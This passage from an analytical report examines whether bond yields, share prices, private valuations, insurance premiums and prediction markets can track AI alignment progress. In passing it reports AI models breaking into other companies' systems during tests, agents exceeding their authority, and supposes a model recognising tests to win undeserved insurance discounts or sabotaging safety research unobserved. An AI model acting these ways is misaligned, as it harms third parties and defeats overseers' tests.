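With γ = 2, investors could have lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Many combinations of the two would also fit the change in yields. For example, investors could have raised their growth forecast by 0.05 points while lowering their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome by 0.198 points.

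Added up over 30 releases, these numbers become implausibly large. They come to 1.47 percentage points less growth or a 2.93 percentage point drop in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. A probability can't fall below zero, so in the second case, investors must have started with an estimate of at least 2.93% a year, or about 26% per decade, unless other news raised their estimate between releases. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible and turn to other explanations.

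### How the study changed after 2025

The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered only 2023 and 2024. It included DeepSeek, took the median change across 15 dates and relied on the permutation test. Its estimate was about twice as large: a fall of 0.208 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome per release, or of 0.104 points in growth with γ = 2.

The 2025 version also tested whether yields moved more than usual around releases, regardless of direction, and found that they didn't. This surprised the researchers, who had expected important news to cause large moves both up and down. Instead, the moves were of ordinary size and tended to be downward, which is weaker evidence that investors were learning something important about AI.

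Some of the dates changed too. The date for Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and the date for OpenAI's o1 moved from its full release in December to its preview in September. Each choice is defensible, but a few of them could noticeably change the estimate in a sample this small. The later version is more convincing because it has twice as many dates and a test that allows for clusters.

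### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in both versions are closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) extended the sample to 47 models released up to August 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed. It added models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, and open models from Google and OpenAI.

Fifteen trading days after a closed release, the 30-year yield was 17.6 basis points lower than its usual trend would imply, and after an open release it was 12.8 basis points higher. The average, weighted by number of models, is −2.7 basis points, and when Björkegren pooled all the releases he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The fall around closed releases and the gap between the two groups held up in most of his checks. The rise around open releases was less certain and could have been chance in some checks.

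The effects of several releases are hard to separate because the releases were so close together. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models two days before GPT-5, and Meta released Llama 3.3 the day after o1. Each pair covers almost the same weeks of yield data, so an observer can't directly see whether yields rose in response to one release and fell in response to the other. The regression has to divide the movement between them using what happened around other releases.

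If the pattern is real, it is evidence against the idea that yields respond to AI progress itself, since open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who profits from AI. Open models might also lead many ordinary firms to borrow for their own computing equipment, which would push rates up. When open releases are included, the large cumulative changes in belief that Andrews and Farboodi calculated mostly disappear.

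### Why the two studies disagree about forecasts

Björkegren used the same Metaculus question and 15-day window, but found no clear difference between releases that brought the forecast forward and those that pushed it back. This could be because his sample includes both closed and open models. If good news lowers yields when it comes from a closed model and raises them when it comes from an open one, the two effects will largely cancel.

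He checked this by splitting the closed and open models according to how the forecast moved. Closed releases that brought the forecast forward came with larger falls in yields, as in the first study, and open releases that did so came with a very slightly larger rise. But he calls these estimates extremely imprecise, which is unsurprising with only a couple of dozen models of each type.

Cancellation may be only part of the explanation. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 dates for Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around faster releases, though less significantly. Those dates made up about a third of their enlarged sample, whereas open models made up half of Björkegren's, so less would cancel. The samples also end at different times. Björkegren made this comparison only for 30-year Treasury bonds, while the first study's correlations were strongest at maturities of 10 to 20 years. The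 link between forecasts and yields could also be due to chance in one sample. New releases from 2026 would test it better than further analysis of the same dates.

### Other reasons for yields to fall

Good news about AI could lower yields even if investors expect more growth. One example is Caleb Maresca's model from the previous section, in which wealth shifts towards holders of risky assets. According to the abstract reprinted on Marginal Revolution, the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the bond manager PIMCO, offers a similar explanation, in which households that fear losing their jobs save more. The finding that uncertainty about total consumption barely changed doesn't rule this out, because many people can fear for their own jobs while agreeing on how fast the economy will grow.

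A glut of savings is another possibility. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models owners of capital who save a larger share as they get richer. In the long run, the interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW),

where W is their wealth and θ the strength of their wish to hold wealth. If ρ is 4% and θW rises from 0.5 to 1, the rate falls from 2.7% to 2%. But in the July 2026 version, rates rise during the investment boom and only end up lower afterwards. That could explain a fall in 30-year yields if investors look past the boom. It fits less well with the fall in two-year yields that Andrews and Farboodi found around faster releases.

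AI could also make government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out that growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, productivity growth that was 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. They estimate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in, although a note to the article implies 101.

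In the first study, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around the 17 release dates. The study estimates that this would correspond to roughly 0.01 points of extra yearly growth. Under the consumption model, a similar fall implies lower growth, so an observer who doesn't know which model is right can't tell whether investors became more or less optimistic about the economy.

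Two findings are evidence against the explanation that government debt became safer. The price of insurance against a US government default did not move systematically around releases. The gap between corporate and government yields also didn't widen around faster releases, as it should have if only government debt had become safer. But AI might have made corporate debt safer at the same time, which would hide the effect.

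None of these explanations predicts that yields would fall on good news without rising on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "slower" releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around slower releases and 1.3 around faster ones. Most of that evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

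### Could the fall mean less fear?

Yields fell most when forecasters thought general AI was coming sooner. People who fear that AI will kill everyone usually find that alarming, so their fear should have pushed yields up. The fall in yields could still mean that each release made investors less afraid of catastrophe, which might suggest alignment progress, but this pattern makes that an odd interpretation.

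Less fear of extinction also can't be the only cause within the researchers' framework, because extinction risk doesn't affect the ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same date. Around releases, ordinary Treasury bonds with maturities of nine years or more became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, perhaps because investors expected less inflation. Fear of extinction could still have fallen at the same time, but so could hopes of unlimited abundance.

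A model release is mainly news about capability. Investors learn what the model can do, what it costs and how soon a rival may follow. The system card may contain news about alignment, but it usually comes out with the model, so bond prices can't show whether investors responded to the capability news or the alignment news. The yield changes are therefore a poor measure of alignment progress, even if the releases caused them.

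### What a study of alignment news would need

A better study would start from dates on which the public learned something unexpected about alignment and little about capability. Such dates are scarce; OpenAI, for example, disclosed Astra's lower monitorability when it launched the model. Incidents have a similar problem, because an agent that breaks into another company's servers shows both that it exceeds its instructions and that it is good at hacking. A risk report or outside evaluation published some time after a launch would better separate alignment news from capability news, if it covered a model whose abilities were already well known.

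Several graders would then have to label each item as good or bad news without seeing how bonds reacted, and publish how often they agreed. A forecasting question about AI catastrophe could supplement their judgment if enough people answered it. The researchers should also publish the dates, windows and tests before looking at any prices, so that they couldn't move a date to get a better result.

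Even a well-designed study could miss progress, because good alignment news may both lower the risk of extinction and raise expected growth, which would push interest rates in opposite directions. Comparing US government bonds with foreign and corporate bonds, and with insurance against default, would help to rule out fiscal explanations but would not separate these two effects.

The effects are also likely to be small. Suppose that a reassuring report lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 0.10% to 0.09%. That would be a large improvement in relative terms, but it would lower yields by only one basis point. For an average effect to be twice its standard error, the study needs about

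n = (2 × s / effect)²

independent pieces of news, where s is the standard deviation of yield changes over the window. If yields typically move by 6 basis points a day, a one-day window requires 144 pieces of news, and a window of 15 trading days on either side requires more than 4,000. One-day windows are therefore the only realistic choice, and they work only if the news doesn't leak. At one suitable announcement a week, collecting 144 would take almost three years.

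## Share prices, company valuations and customer demand

Unlike bond yields, share prices might distinguish careful companies from careless ones, because a company's shares should fall if investors expect an AI accident to cost it money. But investors also care about sales, competitors and interest rates, and they bear only part of the harm from an accident.

### How shares reacted to ChatGPT

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, treated the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as the moment when investors noticed both the benefits and the dangers of generative AI. They sorted listed American companies by the ESG rating the agency MSCI had given them before the release. They left out technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than develop it.

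For each company, they calculated the abnormal return, which is the part of a share's return that the overall market doesn't explain:

AR = (R − R_f) − β(R_m − R_f),

where R is the return on the share, R_m the return on the market, R_f the return on a safe asset and β how strongly the share usually moves with the market. They then added up the abnormal returns from one trading day before the release to ten after it.

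The lowest-rated fifth of companies lost 2.9 percentage points on average, and the highest-rated fifth gained about 1.0. After controls for size, debt, industry and other characteristics, the lowest fifth still did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth. Differences among the other fifths were small and statistically insignificant, so investors seem to have penalized the lowest-rated companies more than they rewarded the highest-rated.

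The effect was concentrated in companies highly exposed to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang counted a company as exposed if it was above the median on three measures: growth in staff with AI skills, the share of its work that generative AI could do, and the data it held. About 17% of companies qualified. Exposed companies in the lowest fifth did about 4.8 points worse than others, while among less exposed companies the rating made no significant difference. A general preference for well-run companies would not easily produce this pattern.

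Within the rating, the social score mattered, especially the part on privacy and data security. The environmental and governance scores had no significant effect.

The main weakness is that this is one event, so any other news that hurt poorly rated, AI-exposed companies between 29 November and 14 December 2022 would have produced the same result.

### What the ratings stand in for

The study concerns how well companies that use AI manage its social risks, such as data leaks and discrimination. It does not measure how well any model is aligned. An insurer and a hospital chain could use the same model but receive very different ratings. The ratings also predate ChatGPT, so they can't reflect the behaviour of any model a company adopted later.

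ESG agencies often disagree about the same company, so Ceccarelli and Wang repeated the analysis with ratings from two other agencies and got similar results. They also tested the ratings against later outcomes, a check that AI safety ratings lack, and found that companies with higher ratings in October 2022 were significantly less likely to suffer cyberattacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024. The ratings therefore have some criterion validity as a measure of data security, though not of alignment.

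### Paying for protection against a crash

Option prices are separate evidence of what investors feared. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. If a share trades at $100, a put with a fixed price of $70 works like insurance against a crash. It is worth $20 at expiry if the share has fallen to $50, and nothing if the share is above $70. When such puts become expensive relative to puts with a fixed price closer to $100, investors are worried about a crash in particular, not just ordinary ups and downs.

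After ChatGPT's release, crash protection became relatively more expensive for companies with low ESG ratings than for those with high ones. Skewness, which compares the weight of large falls against large gains in option prices, also shifted further towards large falls at low-rated companies.

Analysts, meanwhile, did not revise their profit forecasts differently for the two groups. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors demanded a higher return for bearing the risk of a crash, rather than expecting lower profits. In their model, a company's value is

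V = (π − p × L) / (r + λ),

where π is its profit in a year without an AI incident, p the probability of an incident, L the resulting loss, r the ordinary required return and λ the extra return for crash risk. Poor management raises p and L, which reduces expected profit, and it also raises λ, which makes investors pay less for each dollar of that profit.

The option evidence is weaker than the share-price evidence. The result for crash protection narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. Neither option measure responded significantly more to the social score at AI-exposed companies, so on their own they don't show that the fear is about AI. The researchers note that fewer companies had option data and that these measures are noisy. The analysts' forecasts are also ambiguous, because an analyst who forecasts the most likely profit may ignore a 1% chance of a disaster that investors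 take into account.

A second test came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within five days. Press reports attributed the decision partly to disagreements over safety, and the decision contained no news about what AI could do. In the three days around the removal, shares in companies with an ESG rating one standard deviation higher returned about 0.5 percentage points more. The link was again stronger among companies exposed to AI.

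This is the closest the study comes to news about AI safety. But most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to resign, so investors may have worried that an important supplier would collapse. That would explain a fall in AI-exposed shares, although it is less clear why shares in poorly rated companies fell most.

### Why risky companies can do better afterwards

From January 2023 to December 2024, the ranking reversed. Ceccarelli and Wang's portfolio, which bought the lowest-rated fifth of AI-exposed companies and bet against the highest-rated fifth, gained about 55%. The same strategy among less exposed companies gained about 16%, which was not significant after adjusting for standard risk factors.

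The researchers interpret the 55% as compensation for risk. Suppose a share is expected to pay $10 a year indefinitely and investors require a return of 8%, so it costs $125. Bad news about crash risk makes them require 10%, and the price falls to $100. Anyone who buys after the news can expect a return of 10% a year instead of 8%, even though the company is no safer. If the company reinvests its profits instead of paying them out, its share price will also rise faster than before.

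An observer who started watching the day after the bad news would therefore see the riskier company's shares outperform the safer company's, so a rising share price does not necessarily mean that risk has fallen.

This reasoning is sound, but it probably explains only a little of the 55%. A 4% fall in the price of the share that pays $10 a year would raise its expected return from 8% to about 8.3%. After adjusting for risk factors, the portfolio returned 8 to 9 basis points a day, or more than 20% a year. Unless investors already demanded a very large premium before ChatGPT, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as luck or unexpectedly good business at these companies. Ceccarelli and Wang put more weight on the contrast between the two portfolios than on the size of the gain. They note that there were only 211 exposed companies to choose from and that the figures exclude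 trading costs.

### AI shares as protection against AI

The shares of companies that develop AI could rise on frightening news. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) explains this with a model in which investors buy AI shares to protect themselves against losing their income to AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from his outline. He warns that a proposition in the paper about when people would want to block AI development is incorrect as written. The price calculations don't depend on it.

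In the model, AI has a small chance each year of suddenly advancing so far that total consumption rises by 50%. But the typical household's share of the total halves, so its consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The gains go to people who own private AI capital. Households can't buy founders' stakes, or shares in companies that don't exist yet, so they buy listed AI shares as the next best protection. In a sudden advance, the dividends on these shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by only 20%.

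Chen assumes that the household strongly dislikes uneven consumption (γ = 4), so an extra dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴ ≈ 3.2 times as much to it after the fall in consumption as it would have been without the fall. Investors will therefore pay a lot today for shares that do well when consumption falls this way.

| Yearly chance of a sudden advance | Chance that the advance causes extinction | Price of AI shares | Price of other shares |
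|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Prices are expressed as multiples of the yearly dividend. News that doubles the chance of a sudden advance raises the price of AI shares by 71%. If the same news also convinces investors that such an advance has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, AI shares still rise by 32%. Fear of extinction reduces the gain because nobody would be left to collect the dividends.

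The sudden advance also doesn't have to involve misalignment, since a model that does exactly what its owners want can still take other people's jobs. So even if the theory is right, a high price for AI shares would reflect fear of losing income more than fear of misaligned models.

Chen offers little evidence that investors behave this way. The figures in the table come from assumed values. Chen also notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that growing profits could explain part of the difference.

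### Alphabet and Meta after the 2026 disclosures

In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. In September Google disclosed three similar intrusions by Gemini. According to news reports, neither company's shares moved much.

| Shares | Reported move | Closing change in the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, before trading, probably on 6 August | −0.09% | −0.2% and −0.1% |
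| Alphabet (Google's parent), after hours on 18 September | +0.25% | Not comparable |
| Alphabet, during trading, probably on 21 September | +0.33% | +1.49% and +2.26% |

The share moves come from dpa-AFX's *Meta-Aktie stabil*, Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* and dpa-AFX's *Alphabet-Aktie steigt*. The index figures come from La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 8/6/2026* (2026) and RTTNews' *Wall Street Surges As Crude Oil Slumps* (2026).

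None of these moves is an abnormal return of the kind Ceccarelli and Wang calculated. Subtracting the S&P 500's rise from Alphabet's on 21 September would give about −1.2 percentage points, but this isn't good evidence of a reaction because it compares a price from the middle of the day with an index that kept rising until the close. The same report also covered a privacy fine of more than €400 million for Google, so even a proper abnormal return would combine the effects of two pieces of bad news.

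The Meta figure comes from before trading on 6 August and shows the change since the previous close, so it would miss any fall on 5 August. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* dates Meta's statement to 5 August and says that The Information had reported the story earlier that day. The Nasdaq lost 0.8% that day, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/5/2026* (2026).

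On Saturday 19 September, before the first full day of trading after news of the hack, *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) reported that the share price had not reacted.

Even if both shares had moved exactly with the market, that would rule out very little. Suppose a company is worth $4 trillion and its abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from day to day. A one-day move would have to exceed about 3%, or $120 billion, to stand out. Investors could expect an incident to cost the company tens of billions of dollars without a detectable effect on the share price.

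Investors may also have expected the news. Google was the fourth developer to report such intrusions, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If investors already thought it 80% likely that Gemini had done something similar, the disclosure would have moved the price only a fifth as much as a complete surprise would have.

Investors may not have considered it bad news either. Google said that Gemini had stopped each time it recognised a real company's system, and Google did not count the incidents as misalignment. Investors can be just as calm about security failures unrelated to AI models. Gizmodo's *Google Investors Surprisingly Chill About Major Data Breach* describes an earlier leak from one of Google's databases, after which Alphabet's shares closed slightly higher.

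### Talent and the pace of development

Share prices moved much more after other AI news. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% within a week in June 2026, when John Jumper left for Anthropic and Noam Shazeer for OpenAI. Morningstar's *Alphabet* attributed the fall to worries that the company was losing ground in AI. The departures concerned Alphabet's ability to compete, which affects its future profits more directly than a test that went wrong without causing lasting damage.

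Investors also reacted to the prospect of slower development. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026) reports that AI shares fell worldwide on the first trading day after Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An index of chip makers lost 5.9%, while an index of software companies gained 3.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026).

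Oil prices rose that day and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, so the essay was not the only influence on share prices. But neither easily explains why software companies gained while chip makers fell. Slower AI development explains both, since it would mean fewer chip orders and a later threat to software companies that AI might replace. Chen's model also fits, because protection against a sudden advance is worth less if the advance becomes less likely.

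If a slowdown gives researchers more time to make models reliable, it is good for safety. AI share prices would fall anyway, and someone who treated them as a safety indicator would wrongly conclude that safety had worsened.

### Valuing companies without a share price

OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price that could move when news of their models' intrusions broke in July. In June, both were still preparing to list their shares later in the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Did Google’s AI Ambitions Take A Hit Twice In A Week?* (2026).

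A private company's valuation usually comes from a funding round, in which the company and a few investors agree on a price for new shares. The valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. These investors may see information that the public doesn't, which could make their judgment more useful. But companies raise money only every few months, so nobody can compare the price just before an incident with the price just after it.

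A valuation can also rise while investors become more worried. Let W be what a company would be worth if nothing went badly wrong, and q the probability of an accident that leaves its shares worthless. Its value is then

V = (1 − q) × W.

In an invented example, W doubles from $400 billion to $800 billion during a year of incidents, while q rises from 5% to 20%. The valuation still grows by 68%, from $380 billion to $640 billion, because the rise in expected profits outweighs the rise in perceived danger to shareholders, even though that danger quadruples.

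Much of the danger falls on people other than shareholders, who can't lose more than their shares are worth. If the company in the example caused $2 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most $640 billion and others would bear the rest. Even perfectly informed investors would therefore underprice the risk of the largest accidents.

An AI company's stock market listing could also change other companies' share prices. In Chen's model, investors overpay for listed AI shares because they can't buy private ones, and most of the premium disappears once they can trade all AI capital. If households could buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, they might pay less for Alphabet shares, even without any news about Alphabet or safety.

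American companies that offer shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing the main risks. Investors can sue over important omissions, so companies have good reason to list every risk they can identify. A general warning that models may behave in unintended ways would therefore be about as uninformative as the existence of a legally required safety framework.

Specific facts would be more informative, because a company can face legal claims if it misstates them. A prospectus could disclose how much the company spends on safety, how many serious incidents it has had, what its insurance excludes, or whether its board is allowed to put safety ahead of profit.

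### What customers pay for

Customers might punish unreliable models more directly than investors do. A business whose coding agent deletes files can switch to another supplier the same day. Ceccarelli and Wang's results suggest one motive for choosing a supplier carefully, since investors marked down AI-exposed companies they expected to handle data badly. But the study doesn't cover which AI suppliers these companies used or what they paid.

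Sales and downloads are hard to interpret because people choose a model for several reasons. A rise in downloads of Anthropic's Claude after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, could come from people who trust Claude more, people who oppose the Pentagon's position, or people who had just seen the name in the news. Curious users would probably leave within weeks, while opponents of the Pentagon's position might stay for years without caring how reliably the model follows instructions.

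A survey experiment could separate buyers' motives better than download figures can. Researchers would show buyers pairs of products and randomly vary the price, quality, safety record and political associations of each. If buyers were equally likely to choose an ordinary subscription at $20 and an otherwise identical one with a better safety record at $23, they would value the better record at $3. People may claim to care more about safety in a survey than they do when paying, so researchers would also need to check the answers against real purchases.

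Product quality is the hardest factor to separate from alignment. An agent that stays within its instructions is both better aligned and more useful, as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates. Comparing only products of equal quality would therefore exclude some of the behaviour that makes customers prefer a well-aligned model, while ignoring quality would count customers who just wanted faster or more accurate answers as if they had chosen the model for its alignment.

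Customers can see that a model ignored a request or invented a source, but they are unlikely to find out whether it would sabotage safety research in a rare situation. They may also prefer a model with fewer safeguards if the safeguards protect other people and hinder the customers' own work. Strong demand is therefore better evidence that a model is reliable in everyday use than that it behaves well when unobserved.

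Steady sales after the 2026 intrusions would not prove that customers were indifferent to safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed similar incidents within about two months, so a customer who wanted one of the most capable models had no obviously safer developer to switch to. Otherwise, the intrusions might have been a good test of whether customers would leave a supplier over safety, since they involved party politics less than a dispute with the military would.

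## Insurance and prediction markets

A share price reflects everything investors expect of a company. Insurance policies and prediction-market contracts pay out on a stated event, so their prices seem to measure AI risk more directly. If an insurer charges twice as much to cover one AI agent as another, the first may be twice as likely to go wrong.

### What goes into a premium

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a simple formula for pricing cover for AI agents:

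premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three terms adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once.

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 requests a year, one request in a million causes a loss, and the average loss is $200,000. The expected loss is then $20,000 a year. If the three adjustments are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.25 and the insurer wants a 10% margin, the premium is

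20,000 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.25 / 0.9 = $50,000.

The premium would double if the customer used the agent twice as much, and it would fall if the insurer accepted a lower profit margin to win business, even if the model stayed the same.

A real premium also has to cover salaries, claims handling and the cost of holding capital. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to allow for expenses, capital and unusually bad losses. This assumed figure illustrates how far a premium can exceed the expected loss.

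An insurer needs enough capital to pay claims in a bad year. In this invented example, an insurer has 1,000 policies that each pay $1 million if an agent fails, and it expects ten claims a year in every row of the table.

| Chance that an agent fails in a year | Expected claims | Claims in a one-in-100 year |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, independently of the others | 10 | About 18 |
| Either 0.2% or 1.8%, and the insurer can't tell which | 10 | About 27 |
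| 1%, but all the agents share one model and fail together | 10 | 1,000 |

To cover a bad year, an insurer needs $18 million if the agents fail independently but $1 billion if they fail together, even though the average agent is no more dangerous. An insurer without $1 billion in capital will charge far more or refuse coverage.

The industry describes its problem in similar terms. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who says insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of the market for models that businesses build on.

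### Who has excluded AI

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, wanted to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the insurer could refuse to pay if someone suing a policyholder merely alleged that AI was involved.

Two months later, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes their scope. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) that arises from generative AI. A second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to cover for products and completed work.

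Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among the insurers that have filed for AI exclusions, according to CSIS. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026.

That count would be a poor indicator because it mostly measures paperwork. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. An AIG spokesman said the company adopts ISO's forms automatically, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. ISO is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

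Cyber insurers have mostly kept covering AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are generally clarifying policy wording rather than adding exclusions, although some are discussing exclusions for failures that hit many customers at once. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, notes that few cyber policies exclude attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The victim of a rogue agent may therefore be covered, but the agent's developer might struggle to claim on its own cyber policy.

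### Who offers cover, and whether tests affect the price

| Insurer | What the policy covers | Highest limit reported |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performing below an agreed level (sold since 2018) | $50 million |
| Armilla AI | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents | $50 million |
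| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI (since January 2026) | Not reported |
| Cowbell | Small American businesses using agents (from 1 January 2027) | Not reported |

Cowbell's policy comes closest to insuring against misalignment. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it covers losses from systems that exceed their authority or act without required approval. But it also covers inaccurate outputs, data exposure and runaway usage charges, so even a good record of its premiums over time would reflect several risks combined.

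Some insurers test the systems they cover. Munich Re agrees with the customer on a target accuracy or error rate, and it did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool before insuring it. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors. AIUC certifies agents under a standard that requires them to pass performance tests every quarter. AIUC's founders include a former chief operating officer of METR, according to Fortune (2025).

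Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test scores directly in setting prices. Trout works for AIUC, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but it has precedents. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. AI insurers don't appear to publish comparable discounts, so outsiders can't tell how much a better test result would lower a premium.

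A model that recognises when it is being tested could earn its owner an undeserved discount on premiums. The insurer would then lose money on claims, which gives it a reason to find better tests. Unlike the AI Safety Index or SaferAI's percentages, premiums can be checked against an outcome, the cost of insured losses. But most of those losses have nothing to do with whether a model pursues its own goals.

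Competition can also weaken insurers' check on safety. CSIS cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that found cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on their customers' security.

### What an exclusion means

Insurers mostly say that they lack data on AI, so their exclusions are not clear evidence that experts consider it dangerous. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, it reported that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". AI losses also vary enormously. A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

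Many of the claims that worry insurers have little to do with alignment. Anthropic's settlement concerned copyright, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used AI to impersonate its executives. In the Arup case, the AI may have done what the criminals wanted.

Insurers could therefore add exclusions even if models' behaviour hadn't changed. They could also drop exclusions after a few years of claims had shown what a typical loss costs, even if models had become somewhat less reliable. The absence of an exclusion isn't reassuring either. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that don't mention AI, so insurers don't price most of this risk separately.

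### Why catastrophes are missing from the price

A policy pays only up to its limit. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of a $2 million loss and a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion one. Its expected loss is $10.1 million. With a limit of $50 million and no deductible, the insurer expects to pay

0.05 × $2 million + 0.001 × $50 million = $150,000.

If the catastrophe cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the insurer would still expect to pay $150,000. If the developer halved the chance of the $10 billion catastrophe, expected harm would fall by $5 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment by only $25,000. The premium is therefore a much better indicator of the risk of small accidents than of large ones.

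Even the largest developers can't buy much more cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025. Testudo's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that cover in the billions isn't available anywhere.

Contracts further reduce how much of the harm developers' insurance premiums reflect. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a customer pays $1 million a year and an agent causes it $30 million of damage, OpenAI owes at most $1 million. OpenAI separately protects customers against some intellectual-property claims.

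The customer's insurer may not cover the rest either. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by defects in the underlying model, because such defects could affect thousands of policyholders at once. The exclusion is sensible for an insurer, but the price of a policy that includes it mainly measures the customer's safeguards. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, since the insurer would need detailed logs to tell a model defect from a customer's mistake.

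Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to pay most of the cost of larger ones. They accept that nobody can insure against extinction.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract settles soon, a price of 20 cents suggests that traders consider the event about 20% likely. Traders stake real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. Users of Metaculus, whose forecasts the bond researchers used to classify model releases, state probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of trading contracts.

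| Question, paraphrased | Platform | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| When will the first general AI system be announced? | Metaculus | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car and reaches set scores on two benchmarks |
| If a global catastrophe happens by 2100, will AI be the cause? | Metaculus | The world's population falls by at least 10% within five years, mainly because of an AI failure |
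| Which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month? | Polymarket, real money | The Arena leaderboard |

Only the question about catastrophe concerns safety. It is conditional, so a reader has to combine it with a forecast of whether any such catastrophe will happen. As a hypothetical example, a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 50% chance that AI would be the cause imply a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters lose points for a wrong answer to the conditional question only if a catastrophe occurs, so they have little reason to think hard about it.

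### Why a long-dated price isn't a probability

Real money introduces another problem, because traders want compensation for waiting. At a 5% discount rate, a contract that pays $1 in ten years on a 50% event is worth

0.5 × $1 / 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $0.31.

Someone who read the 31-cent price as a probability would underestimate the 50% chance by 19 percentage points. The opposite contract, which pays if the event doesn't happen, is also worth 31 cents. Exchanges usually require the two sides to put up $1 between them. If the exchange pays no interest on that dollar, someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance will buy "yes" below 31 cents and "no" when "yes" costs more than 69 cents. At prices in between, they will buy neither.

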